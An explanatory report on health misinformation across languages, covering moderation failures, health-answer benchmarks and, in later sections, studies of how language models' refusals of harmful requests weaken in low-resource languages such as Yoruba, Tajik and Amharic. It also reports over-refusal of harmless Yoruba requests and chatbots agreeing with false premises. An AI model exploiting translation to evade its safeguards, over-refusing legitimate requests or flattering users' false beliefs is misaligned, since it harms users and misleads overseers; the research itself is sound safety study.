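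Outsourcing companies employ many of these moderators. The moderators interviewed had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, or around one every half a minute in an eight-hour shift. Most large US platforms apply the same rules worldwide, while TikTok adapts some of its rules to the region or country. Neither approach ensures that a moderator understands the dialect. A Tunisian moderator might have to judge a post from the Gulf, and Kenyans review most of the Swahili posts from Tanzania.

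Some harmful posts stay up as a result. One major company brought in Quechua-speaking moderators only a few years ago. They worked from rules that the company had translated from English into Spanish, and they left some harmful posts up because the offensive terms had no Spanish equivalent. Several users said they switched to Quechua to post things that platforms would probably have removed in Spanish. Tamil speakers complained that caste-based insults stayed online even after they reported them.

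Platforms also remove harmless posts, according to the people interviewed. One user repeatedly reported harassing messages, which stayed up. When the user posted screenshots of the messages, the platform took the screenshots down.

The removal figures in the table come from users' own accounts, and some of the removals were no doubt correct, so the figures are not error rates. Swahili speakers, who reported the fewest removals, most often said they had broken the rules. Local partner organizations circulated the survey, so the respondents may not be typical of users in their countries. Some people in the Quechua group posted only in Spanish, so the 42% does not describe how Quechua posts were treated. Measuring errors properly would require independent speakers of each language to review a random sample of posts, including ones that moderators left up.

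The Tanzanian platform JamiiForums offers a possible alternative by relying mainly on human moderators and assigning them posts from their own countries. Elswah and colleagues found this promising, but the forum has only three million users, so it is unclear whether Facebook or YouTube could do the same.

Most of the examples concern hate speech, harassment and politics rather than health. Better moderation might not remove many posts about false cures. Meta removes misinformation when it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes, and a post claiming that ginger cures diabetes might not meet that standard. Fact-checkers or other users would then have to correct it.

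### Why automated moderation fails

There are too many posts for human moderators alone, so companies also use software. In *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts about the software's failures in the same four languages. The experts worked at universities, start-ups, moderation contractors and large companies, including Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. The two studies share an author, so their agreement is less striking than agreement between independent teams.

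Researchers faced restricted access to data as well as a shortage of it. Social media users write a great deal in Swahili or Tamil, but the platforms control access to these posts. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts, and TikTok limited its research access to the United States and Europe. One researcher in Tanzania could no longer study how hate speech had changed between two Kenyan elections. Others gave up studying online harms in their regions.

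The experts also blamed a lack of investment. A former Meta employee said the company's safety team put the United States first because most of the revenue came from Western markets. Small start-ups reported that large companies wanted their data and tools but would not pay for them. Academic researchers often relied on students or volunteers to label examples, and one team working on Quechua needed months to label even a small set.

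More money for labeling would help only if the labelers understood the posts. One company gave Kenyan moderators posts in Swahili dialects they did not understand, partly because its software could not tell the dialects apart. Tools built around American usage make other mistakes. Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, failed to detect that Kenyans were using "dawg", a friendly term in the United States, as an insult.

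Some failures come from how language models split text into fragments, based on how often sequences of letters occur. This method suits English fairly well, but Quechua puts more meaning into each word. "Rimanqakuma", which means "they will definitely speak", combines a root for speaking with endings for the future and for emphasis. If the software splits the word in the wrong places, the model may not learn what the parts mean.

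Filters may also reduce words to their roots before checking them. One tool that does this turned a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout", and the filter let it through. Tools also often misidentify the language when people write Tamil in Latin letters or mix it with English.

More text alone would not fix these problems. A Quechua linguist reported better results after splitting words according to grammar, which requires expertise rather than large amounts of data. Company staff nonetheless preferred large models, partly because using them spares people from distressing work.

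The interviews make these explanations plausible but do not show which matters most. For example, they do not show whether a platform would catch more harmful posts by hiring ten more Tamil speakers or by improving its word splitting. The multilingual models that the researchers criticized by name, such as mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, are much older than today's leading assistants, and newer models may have overcome some of the difficulties. Guard models for assistants need separate tests.

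### A vaccine rumor in northern Nigeria

Corrections can also fail because people distrust whoever makes them. In 2003, political and religious leaders in Kano, Kaduna and Zamfara, three states in Nigeria's mainly Hausa-speaking north, told parents to refuse the polio vaccine. Jegede recounts in *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (2007) that these leaders claimed the vaccine might contain HIV, cancer-causing substances or drugs that make people infertile. Many families already distrusted Western medicine. In 1996 the drug company Pfizer had tested an antibiotic on children in Kano during a meningitis epidemic, and some of the children had died.

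Nigeria's federal government had the vaccine tested and declared it safe, but Kano continued its boycott. The state resumed vaccination in July 2004, after about 11 months, using vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. Nigeria's polio cases rose from roughly 200 in 2002 to nearly 800 in 2004, and the virus spread from the north to more than a dozen other countries.

Officials had suspended the campaign, so even parents who wanted the vaccine had trouble getting it, and the rise in cases therefore does not measure how many parents believed the rumor. One episode also cannot show how often rumors do this much damage, and this rumor spread before social media was common. The episode does suggest that an accurate answer in Hausa might not have been enough, because the dispute was largely about whom to trust. An assistant made by an American company could meet the same suspicion.

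### Whether fact-checks change health beliefs

Experiments are more encouraging, with exceptions. In *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Reading a fact-check reduced belief in false claims about several subjects, including COVID-19, by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later, and the results varied little between countries.

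Carey, Chi and colleagues (2020) found in *The Effects of Corrective Information about Disease Epidemics and Outbreaks* that corrections in Brazil about Zika, a virus spread by mosquitoes, did not reduce the false beliefs they targeted and made people less accurate about other facts. Corrections about yellow fever, a more familiar disease, worked better. Neither kind changed people's intentions to protect themselves.

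Messages from a trusted sender may help counter misinformation. In *Countering Misinformation via WhatsApp* (2020), Bowles, Larreguy and Liu worked with a Zimbabwean civil society group that sent messages about COVID-19 to its newsletter subscribers. The researchers randomized when people received the messages. Knowledge of the disease rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest improvement, and the share of people breaking lockdown rules fell by an estimated 30 percentage points. The lockdown estimate came from an indirect survey question rather than observed behavior, and the subscribers had already chosen to hear from the group.

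None of these experiments tested the same correction in both a high-resource and a low-resource language, so it remains unclear whether a fact-check in Hausa persuades people as well as one in English. The researchers also made sure participants received the corrections. Outside an experiment, a Hausa speaker with a false belief about a vaccine would first have to come across a fact-check, or doubt the claim enough to send it to a tipline.

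## Tests of health answers across languages

An assistant cannot correct a false belief about diabetes in Swahili if it lacks the facts in that language. In the simplest tests, researchers ask neutral health questions in several languages and check the answers. These tests don't cover the harder situation in which a user states a mistaken belief or disputes what the assistant says.

### From GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026

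Early results were poor even in some of the world's largest languages. *Better to Ask in English* (2023), a Georgia Institute of Technology study presented in 2024, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on more than 2,000 health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. According to Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages*, 10% of the English answers were unacceptable, compared with 20% in Spanish, 23% in Chinese and about 45% in Hindi. These figures are rough because GPT-3.5 graded its own answers and people checked only some of the grades. Translation errors may also have made the Chinese and Hindi results worse.

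OpenAI's next models did much better. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) compared three of them on multiple-choice questions about college medicine, in English and 11 African languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in five of the 12 languages.

| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.6 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| Zulu | 36.4 | 64.7 | 72.8 |
| Igbo | 34.1 | 61.3 | 68.2 |
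| Amharic | 26.6 | 39.3 | 56.6 |
| Bambara | 30.1 | 36.4 | 42.8 |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and GPT-3.5 did barely better than that in Amharic. GPT-4o scored higher in Zulu than GPT-3.5 did in English, but scores in Bambara, spoken mainly in Mali, improved far less. Google Translate produced these versions of the questions, so garbled wording could explain some of the remaining gap.

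Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of newer models, *HealMed*. They used software to translate 1,000 English medical questions into eight languages, including Swahili and Zulu, and asked two medical experts fluent in each language to correct every translation. They then tested 14 models. On questions with a fixed answer, five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 79–84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, only 1.9 to 5.5 points below their averages in English and five other well-resourced languages. No downloadable model scored above 60% in the three lower-resource languages.

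Averaging over Thai, Swahili and Zulu probably makes the commercial models look slightly better in African languages than they are. Across all 14 models, accuracy was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. If a commercial model with an average loss of 5.5 points lost nothing in Thai, it would lose an average of about 8 points in Swahili and Zulu, which is still a small gap compared with GPT-3.5's.

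The downloadable models matter to health services that want to run their own systems, perhaps to save money or to keep patients' data in the country. *HealMed* may understate what these models can do, since several of the ones it covers date from 2024. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B averaged 74.7%, close to the 77.3% averaged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best commercial model in the study. Every model had difficulty with Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

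Extra training helped small models, which are cheaper to run. Yang and colleagues trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on translated medical material, and its average accuracy rose from 43.8% to 62.2%. The training material came from the same family of datasets as the test, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that kind of question. Other medical models did not reliably outperform the general models they came from, and some did worse.

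These benchmarks mostly test general medicine, because the questions were first written in English or Spanish. Questions about local facts would probably be harder, as Afolabi and colleagues found with Nigerian statistics. Swahili and Zulu also have more text and tools than most African languages, so a good score in either does not guarantee a good one in Tigrinya.

### Written answers and their grading

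People who consult an assistant get paragraphs of advice, which are harder to grade than multiple-choice answers. *HealMed* includes 400 questions per language that call for written advice. Ten models answered them, and another AI model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on completeness, safety and agreement with medical consensus, among other criteria. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the well-resourced languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones (Thai, Swahili and Zulu). All eight downloadable models scored worse in the lower-resource languages.

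Across the ten models, 10.3% of the English answers scored below 3, compared with 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Language problems were the most common. Half of the Swahili answers misused medical terms, and 31% of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed in another one. Fewer answers had low safety scores (16.6% in Swahili and 22.5% in Zulu), but even an accurate answer about medication may endanger a reader who can't understand it. Few models declined to answer. GPT-4o refused 2% of the Zulu questions and none of the English ones, while GPT-5.4 answered every question in both languages.

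It is unclear how far to trust the AI grader. The researchers asked medical experts to score 45 answers each in Thai, Chinese and Japanese. The grader came within one point of the experts on 96% of the Thai answers but only 64% of the Japanese ones, which it marked too harshly. The researchers did not run this check in Swahili or Zulu, where models write worst and a grader is perhaps most likely to make mistakes. Doctors who speak Zulu could check the grader's accuracy in that language by scoring a few hundred answers from GPT-5.4.

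Translation adds more uncertainty. The experts changed only about 1% of the words in the Zulu questions, yet models' accuracy on a given dataset rose or fell by an average of 5.8 points. Some of this is probably noise, because each dataset has only about 100 fixed-answer questions. But the shift is as large as the whole gap between languages for the best commercial models, so a difference of two or three points on a machine-translated test is very weak evidence that a model performs better in one language than another.

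### Health claims in 21 languages

Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, tested how well seven models check health claims in 21 languages, a task similar to what an assistant must do when someone repeats a rumor. They collected 1,975 claims about food and health that regulators in Britain or the European Union had authorized, and translated them with GPT-4o-mini. Each model labeled each claim as supported or unsupported three times, and the majority label counted as its answer.

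Average accuracy was about 97% in English and 98% in Portuguese, but 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian, so the models made more than three times as many errors in Persian as in English. Accuracy tended to be lower in languages whose grammar is less like English grammar, and Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Turkish also had some of the lowest scores. The seven models included GPT-4.1 and several small downloadable ones. Garg and Fetzer left out the reasoning models of the time, which work through a problem before answering, because they cost too much to run.

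All 1,975 claims were true, so a sycophantic model that agreed with every claim would have scored 100%. The lower score in Persian means that models rejected more true claims in that language, but it does not show that they accepted more false ones. A fairer test would also include claims that the regulators had rejected, which appear in the same registers.

The researchers also tested 9,088 public health claims from an American collection that includes false ones. Error rates ranged from about 28% for the best models to 44% for the worst. In the original collection, about 37% of the claims labeled true or false were false, so answering "true" every time would have produced fewer errors than the worst model. Models did best on COVID-19 and on claims from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Fox News, and worst on general health and on research summaries from Nature's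 website. This may be because developers gave COVID-19 myths a lot of attention and because news outlets write shorter sentences than scientists.

Garg and Fetzer consider the differences between topics at least as large as those between languages. But the comparison by topic used a separate set of claims, apparently only in English, so it cannot show whether a subject that is difficult in English is even harder in Hindi. The 21 languages tested were Hindi and the 20 most common on the web, and none was African.

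### Answers that follow English Wikipedia

When a model answers in Turkish, it may be restating something from a Turkish page or from an English one. Schlicht, Sayin and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A*, tried to find out which, using a dataset they named MultiWikiHealthCare. It covers English, German, Italian, Turkish and Chinese, and they built it in several steps:

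1. They chose popular and controversial health topics, partly from Google search trends, and collected the Wikipedia pages about them.
2. Software based on GPT-4o-mini split the pages into single facts and looked for facts that appeared both in English and in another language.
3. A classifier removed facts that would not help someone looking for health advice, such as the year a country introduced a vaccine.
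4. GPT-4o-mini wrote a question about each remaining fact in the other language, and Google Translate put it into English.
5. Three downloadable models, Llama 3.3, Qwen 3 and Aya, answered both versions.
6. An automatic measure, AlignScore, compared each answer with the matching passages from the English page and from the page in the other language.

The final set had 2,901 questions. When the researchers asked them in German, Italian, Turkish or Chinese, all three models' answers matched the English Wikipedia page better, on average, than the page in the question's language. For Turkish questions, Llama scored 30.9 out of 100 against the English page and 27.4 against the Turkish one. The gap was wider in Chinese (28.1 and 22.4) and tiny in German (18.6 and 18.1). All the scores are low because models add background that the short Wikipedia passages lack.

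The method gives English some advantages. AlignScore works in English, so the researchers translated everything else before scoring it, and when several English passages matched a fact, they counted only the one with the highest score. These advantages could easily explain small differences, such as Llama's in German. The results are consistent with models drawing mostly on English text but don't demonstrate it. Nobody checked the answers or the Wikipedia passages for medical accuracy, so a closer match with English Wikipedia does not mean an answer is more correct.

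The pages differ mainly in how much they cover. Of the facts on the Turkish pages, 92% also appeared in English, but only 34% of the English facts appeared in Turkish. On most of these subjects, a Turkish speaker whose assistant relied on English Wikipedia would lose little and could learn much more. By contrast, only 59% of the facts on the much shorter Chinese pages had a match in English.

Schlicht and colleagues then supplied the models with extra text, to see whether it would change the answers. They used the English questions and translated the local Wikipedia excerpts into English. In a separate test, they retrieved ten articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, by searching for the topic together with a nationality, such as "allergy" and "Turkish". The results for Llama were:

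| Language compared with English | Text supplied | Match with local page | Match with English page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | None | 17.3 | 22.5 |
| Turkish | Turkish Wikipedia excerpt | 78.7 | 59.2 |
| Turkish | PubMed articles | 23.5 | 33.7 |
| German | None | 16.9 | 18.7 |
| German | German Wikipedia excerpt | 80.7 | 27.6 |
| German | PubMed articles | 23.8 | 34.7 |

The local excerpts had a very large effect, but the test was easy. The researchers wrote each question from a particular passage and then gave the model closely matching text, so it could answer largely by repeating that text. The PubMed articles made the answers resemble English Wikipedia more than the local page. The search terms included the nationality, but this was evidently not enough to find local guidance.

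### When English sources help and when they mislead

Following English sources mostly helps with facts that hold everywhere. Insulin works the same way in Addis Ababa and Boston, and far more pages explain it in English than in Amharic. An assistant that ignored those pages in favor of the videos Nigatu and colleagues found would probably give worse answers.

Treatment guidelines are less universal. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, give the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. American doctors decide who needs treatment using a bone density scan and FRAX, a risk calculator with about ten variables. The guideline for German-speaking countries uses a different calculator with more than 50. A patient in Munich whose assistant follows American web pages might arrive at an appointment with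 a score that the doctor doesn't use. This is a fairly minor problem, but advice on when to begin cancer screening also varies by country. Bui and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT could not reliably give each country's recommendations on colorectal cancer.

Knowing the user's language does not solve this. Someone who writes in Spanish could be in Madrid or rural Oaxaca, and a Swahili speaker could be in Kenya or Tanzania. An assistant would do better to ask which country the person is in.

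Benchmarks can penalize correct local answers. *HealthBench*, OpenAI's test of health conversations, uses detailed grading instructions written by doctors. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) applied it to Myna Bolo, a chatbot on sexual and reproductive health for women in India. Answers that cited Indian laws or prices lost points because the instructions were based on American ones. The paper recommends keeping the test and adding checks for each region. Otherwise, a developer trying to raise the chatbot's score might make it less useful to Indian women.

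National guidelines, laws and the availability of drugs are good reasons for a health answer to differ between countries, but the popularity of a cure is not. Some researchers count it as a failure when a model recommends standard Western medicine where many people use herbal remedies. A model should know about these remedies, including whether they interact with prescribed drugs, but recommending ginger for diabetes because local people believe in it would be the error that local adaptation is supposed to prevent.

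Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States whether models should answer medical questions consistently across languages or adapt their answers to the culture. Anthropologists favored adaptation, while medical professionals and language technology researchers were divided. The survey did not include patients, and Bui and colleagues found no study that had measured which approach leads people to better decisions.

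### News claims and state media

Where the sources in a language are unreliable, answers in that language may be unreliable too. The evidence for this comes mainly from news. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false news claims in seven languages for *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025). Their failure rates were:

| Language | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55.0% |
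| Chinese | 51.3% |
| Spanish | 48.0% |
| German | 43.3% |
| English | 43.0% |
| Italian | 38.7% |
| French | 34.3% |

These figures overstate how often the chatbots repeated falsehoods, because NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) includes failures to answer in the rate. The chatbots also did worse in English than in French and Italian, so having more text in a language does not guarantee better answers. NewsGuard attributes the Russian and Chinese results to the amount of state media in those languages. It sells data to AI companies that want to reduce misinformation, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

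A follow-up, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods. In response to ordinary users' questions, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Half of these questions were neutral and half assumed the claim was true, so the rates combine the effects of lacking reliable information and of agreeing with the user. Three chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English. With only ten claims, one or two could greatly affect the averages.

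The sources that chatbots cited support NewsGuard's explanation. Mistral's assistant found no credible evidence that millions had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president when asked in English. When asked in Mandarin, it said the claim was true and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. Chatbots also did worse on claims about Taiwan than on claims about the West in both languages, perhaps because few international outlets cover Taiwanese politics closely. Something similar could happen with health claims in a language where a few publishers supply most of the text, but neither audit tested any.

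### Documents that conflict

Many assistants now search the web before they answer, and the pages they find may disagree. *Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2024), a study from Johns Hopkins University, examined what happens when documents in different languages conflict. The researchers invented a festival and a war, so that models could not rely on anything learned in training, and wrote conflicting accounts of each. They used software to translate the accounts into English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, giving 170 documents.

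The researchers first tested the software that finds documents. On average, 68% of its top ten results were in the language of the question, although each language made up roughly a fifth of the documents. They then gave language models two documents in different languages and checked which one the answer drew on. When one document was in the language of the question, the models used that one 42% of the time and the other 30%. Only 9% of answers included information from both. When neither document was in the user's language, the models used English ones most often (49%) and Arabic ones least often (40%).

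In the Wikipedia study, by contrast, answers stayed closer to English. The difference probably comes from where the models got their information. A model answering from memory draws on training text that is mostly English, whereas a model given documents tends to favor those in the user's language. If this holds for Amharic, connecting an assistant to web search could make some of its answers worse, by replacing what it learned from English medical pages with whatever an Amharic search returns. *Faux Polyglot* tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and left out languages such as Swahili because the researchers could not easily create documents in them.

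Nearly all the languages in the studies of claims, Wikipedia, news and conflicting documents have tens of millions of speakers and plenty of text online. But Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026) included Basque and Kazakh in *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*. They gave nine downloadable models 125 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases, after native speakers revised the translations. Without documents, the models averaged 72.7% in English, 55.6% in Basque and 54.4% in Kazakh. With ten web pages in English, the averages rose to 76.0%, 68.2% and 66.9%.

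A mixture of English pages and pages in the user's language worked best for Basque and Kazakh, bringing accuracy close to that in the larger languages. Pages in the user's language alone were not enough, and hardly any of the pages found in languages other than English came from established medical sources. The benefit also depended on how well a model already scored in a language. English web pages lowered the English score of Qwen 2.5, the largest model in the test, from 84.0% to 82.4%, but raised its Basque score from 53.6% to 65.6%.

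## Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests across languages

A model that gives good answers about vaccines may still agree to write messages claiming that vaccines cause infertility. Refusal tests measure how often a model declines such requests. Researchers usually translate a set of harmful English requests and count the refusals in each language. Careful researchers also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

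These tests cover only part of the problem of health misinformation, because most people who ask about their health aren't asking for anything harmful and can still get a wrong answer. In Hausa, for example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B presented toxic local products as safe for people, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues.

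Refusals matter more when someone sets out to produce misinformation. An assistant that wrote hundreds of Hausa messages claiming that vaccines cause infertility would add to the false claims in a language with few fact-checkers.

### Small downloadable models

In 2023, GPT-4 complied with 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages and fewer than 15% in high-resource ones. Tests published in 2026 found even wider gaps in some small downloadable models. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters. The resource classes below come from the six-class scale, on which class 5 languages have the most resources.

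| Language | Native speakers (millions) | Resource class | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 380 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 5.1 | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 47 | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1.1 | 1 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 8.4 | 1 | 92.0% |

The model complied with harmful requests more often in languages of a lower resource class, regardless of how many speakers they had. Yoruba has about nine times as many native speakers as Belarusian, but the model complied two and a half times as often in Yoruba. The model may refuse more often in Belarusian because the language is similar to Russian, which has far more text online. Tajik is close to Persian but uses the Cyrillic script, which may make it harder for a model to apply what it learned from Persian.

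These rates probably overstate how often the model gave real help. Ivanova counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance, so even a garbled answer in Bashkir would count. By a separate measure, only 16% of harmful requests in Belarusian succeeded. Software translated the prompts, and Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, without native knowledge of the three new languages.

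In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found a similar pattern in three smaller models and 23 languages. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues also counted refusals of harmless requests, which are the second number in each cell below.

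| Model | Swahili | Amharic | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.9% / 9.0% | 4.4% / 5.4% | 43.5% / 39.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6% / 0.8% | 9.8% / 7.0% | 20.8% / 9.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.2% / 1.0% | 72.7% / 14.4% | 66.6% / 30.4% |

The choice of model can matter as much as the language. Gemma refused slightly more harmful requests in Swahili than Qwen refused on average in high-resource languages (85.6%).

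Qwen refused harmful requests more often in Yoruba than in Swahili, but it refused harmless Yoruba requests almost as often as harmful ones. A test with only harmful requests would miss this and make Qwen seem safer in Yoruba. If Qwen treated health questions the same way as the harmless requests, it would refuse two in five reasonable questions in Yoruba.

### Commercial models

The gap is much smaller in commercial models, and in some it is reversed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek with 315 requests, each in ten languages. They varied the settings that control randomness, which gave 61 combinations of model and settings, and sent each request ten times in each language to every combination, collecting 1.9 million answers.

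Overall failure rates ranged from 2.3% for one Claude combination to 28.1% for one version of xAI's Grok. No GPT combination failed more than 6.6% of the time. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier research would suggest, but 22 of the 61 combinations did worst in English, including all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok models failed on 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

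A model might seem safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and attributed only 2.2% of answers to incomprehension. They have no firm explanation for the English results. The requests were originally written in English and may work best in that language, but 22 combinations also did worst in English on a second set of prompts, which other researchers had translated differently.

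Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on another. A test that sends each request once could easily miss this.

The test had flaws. Native speakers found problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations they rated, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". An AI grader judged 45 of the 315 requests to be harmless or mostly harmless. One asked how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card details, and a model that refused to answer it would have scored as safe.

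These results give some reason to doubt that users of commercial assistants face anything like the Tajik figure. But many of the models tested were cheaper versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Swahili was the only language from sub-Saharan Africa.

### The English refusal direction

To learn why small models refuse harmful requests less often in some languages, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) compared the models' internal states in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. These states are the long lists of numbers that a model's successive layers produce as it processes a prompt. The study used harmful and safe prompts in English and four African languages: Twi (spoken in Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

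They built a dataset called LoDNA from an existing English collection of questions that models should not answer. Google Translate produced a first version, native speakers corrected it, and they then rewrote the prompts to sound natural in the local culture. The analysis works as follows:

1. Average the model's internal states for harmful English prompts.
2. Subtract the average for safe English prompts. The difference is the English refusal direction.
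3. Do the same subtraction for harmful and safe prompts in, say, Hausa.
4. Calculate how much of the English direction appears in the Hausa difference. This share is the retained component.

In symbols, if E is the English direction and H is the Hausa difference:

retained component = (E · H) ÷ (E · E) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. The retained component is 100% if the Hausa difference is identical to the English one and zero if the two are unrelated. A negative value means that, along the English direction, the averages for harmful and safe prompts are in the opposite order in Hausa from their order in English.

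The table shows the results for the corrected translations, measured at the models' 16th layer.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Half of the values are negative, and all are below 10% except the one for Swahili in Llama. Swahili had negative values in the other two models, so the language alone cannot explain the exception. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results, including 27.7% for Swahili in Llama, so unnatural wording does not seem to be the main problem.

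Native speakers who read the models' answers found a lot of nonsense, such as unprompted Bible verses in Twi and corrupted Amharic script. But Mistral answered a harmful request in fluent Swahili, which suggests that it understood the request and failed to refuse.

Oppong and colleagues estimated that the models had, on average, about a 1% chance of producing a standard refusal phrase, such as "Samahani" ("sorry" in Swahili). The models did not necessarily comply the other 99% of the time, since they could have refused in other words or produced gibberish. The researchers did not measure an overall refusal rate from the models' answers because they considered AI graders unreliable in the four languages.

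### Whether models recognize harm but fail to act on it

A model might answer a harmful request in Amharic because it does not detect the harm, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. Aziz and colleagues argue that the second explanation accounts for many failures.

They calculated a similar direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every prompt by how far the model's internal state lay along it. Harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones in low-resource languages. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower overall in low-resource languages than in others.

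As a hypothetical example, suppose a model scores each prompt for harmfulness and refuses any that scores above 5. In English, harmful prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. In Amharic, they score about 4 and 1. The scores still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but both fall below 5, so the model refuses neither.

Aziz and colleagues then strengthened the refusal signal inside the models, and refusals increased in many cases. Ivanova did something similar in Qwen2.5-14B, using the English refusal direction. Compliance with harmful requests fell from about 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model could evidently refuse in these languages, though a stronger signal can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

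The findings of Aziz and Oppong conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. Oppong and colleagues also think that models may recognize a harmful request without passing that information to whatever produces refusals. The retained component compares two languages by the gap between their average scores for harmful and safe prompts, so it can be low even when a model recognizes harmful prompts well. In the invented example, the gap is 3 in Amharic and 6 in English, so the retained component is 50%, although the model separates the prompts well in both languages. Even a gap of 0.3 in Amharic, or 5%, could be enough to separate them if the scores within each group varied very little.

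The negative values imply that harmful prompts scored lower than safe ones on average, which is harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' finding that harmful prompts scored clearly higher in every language, including Amharic and Swahili. Both teams tested Llama and Qwen2.5 models of about the same size, but they used different prompts and layers, and they derived the direction from ten languages in one study and only English in the other. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer with the most influence on refusals in each model, which was the 10th in Llama. Ivanova found that the signal in Bashkir was strongest several layers after the one used for English, so measuring every language at the same layer can be misleading. Running both analyses on the same prompts and layers would resolve much of the discrepancy.

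For now, Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they changed the models' internal states and saw their behavior change, while Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations. But failure to act on recognized harm is not the whole explanation, since Ivanova found harmful and harmless prompts poorly separated in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. The cause affects the remedy. A model that already recognizes harm may need only a few examples in a language to adjust its threshold, while one that doesn't would need more training in that language.

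Internal measurements are also a poor guide to how often a model refuses. In Qwen2.5, the retained component was about −1% in both Amharic and Swahili, but Aziz and colleagues found that the model refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 22.9% in Swahili. The models in these three studies have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the leading assistants may work differently.

### Joint testing by governments

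Government institutes have tested somewhat larger models with human reviewers. Singapore led the exercise, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom also took part. Its purpose was to develop a shared way of testing models across languages, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

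*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 tests. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in English, Cantonese, Persian, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions, with no category for health misinformation.

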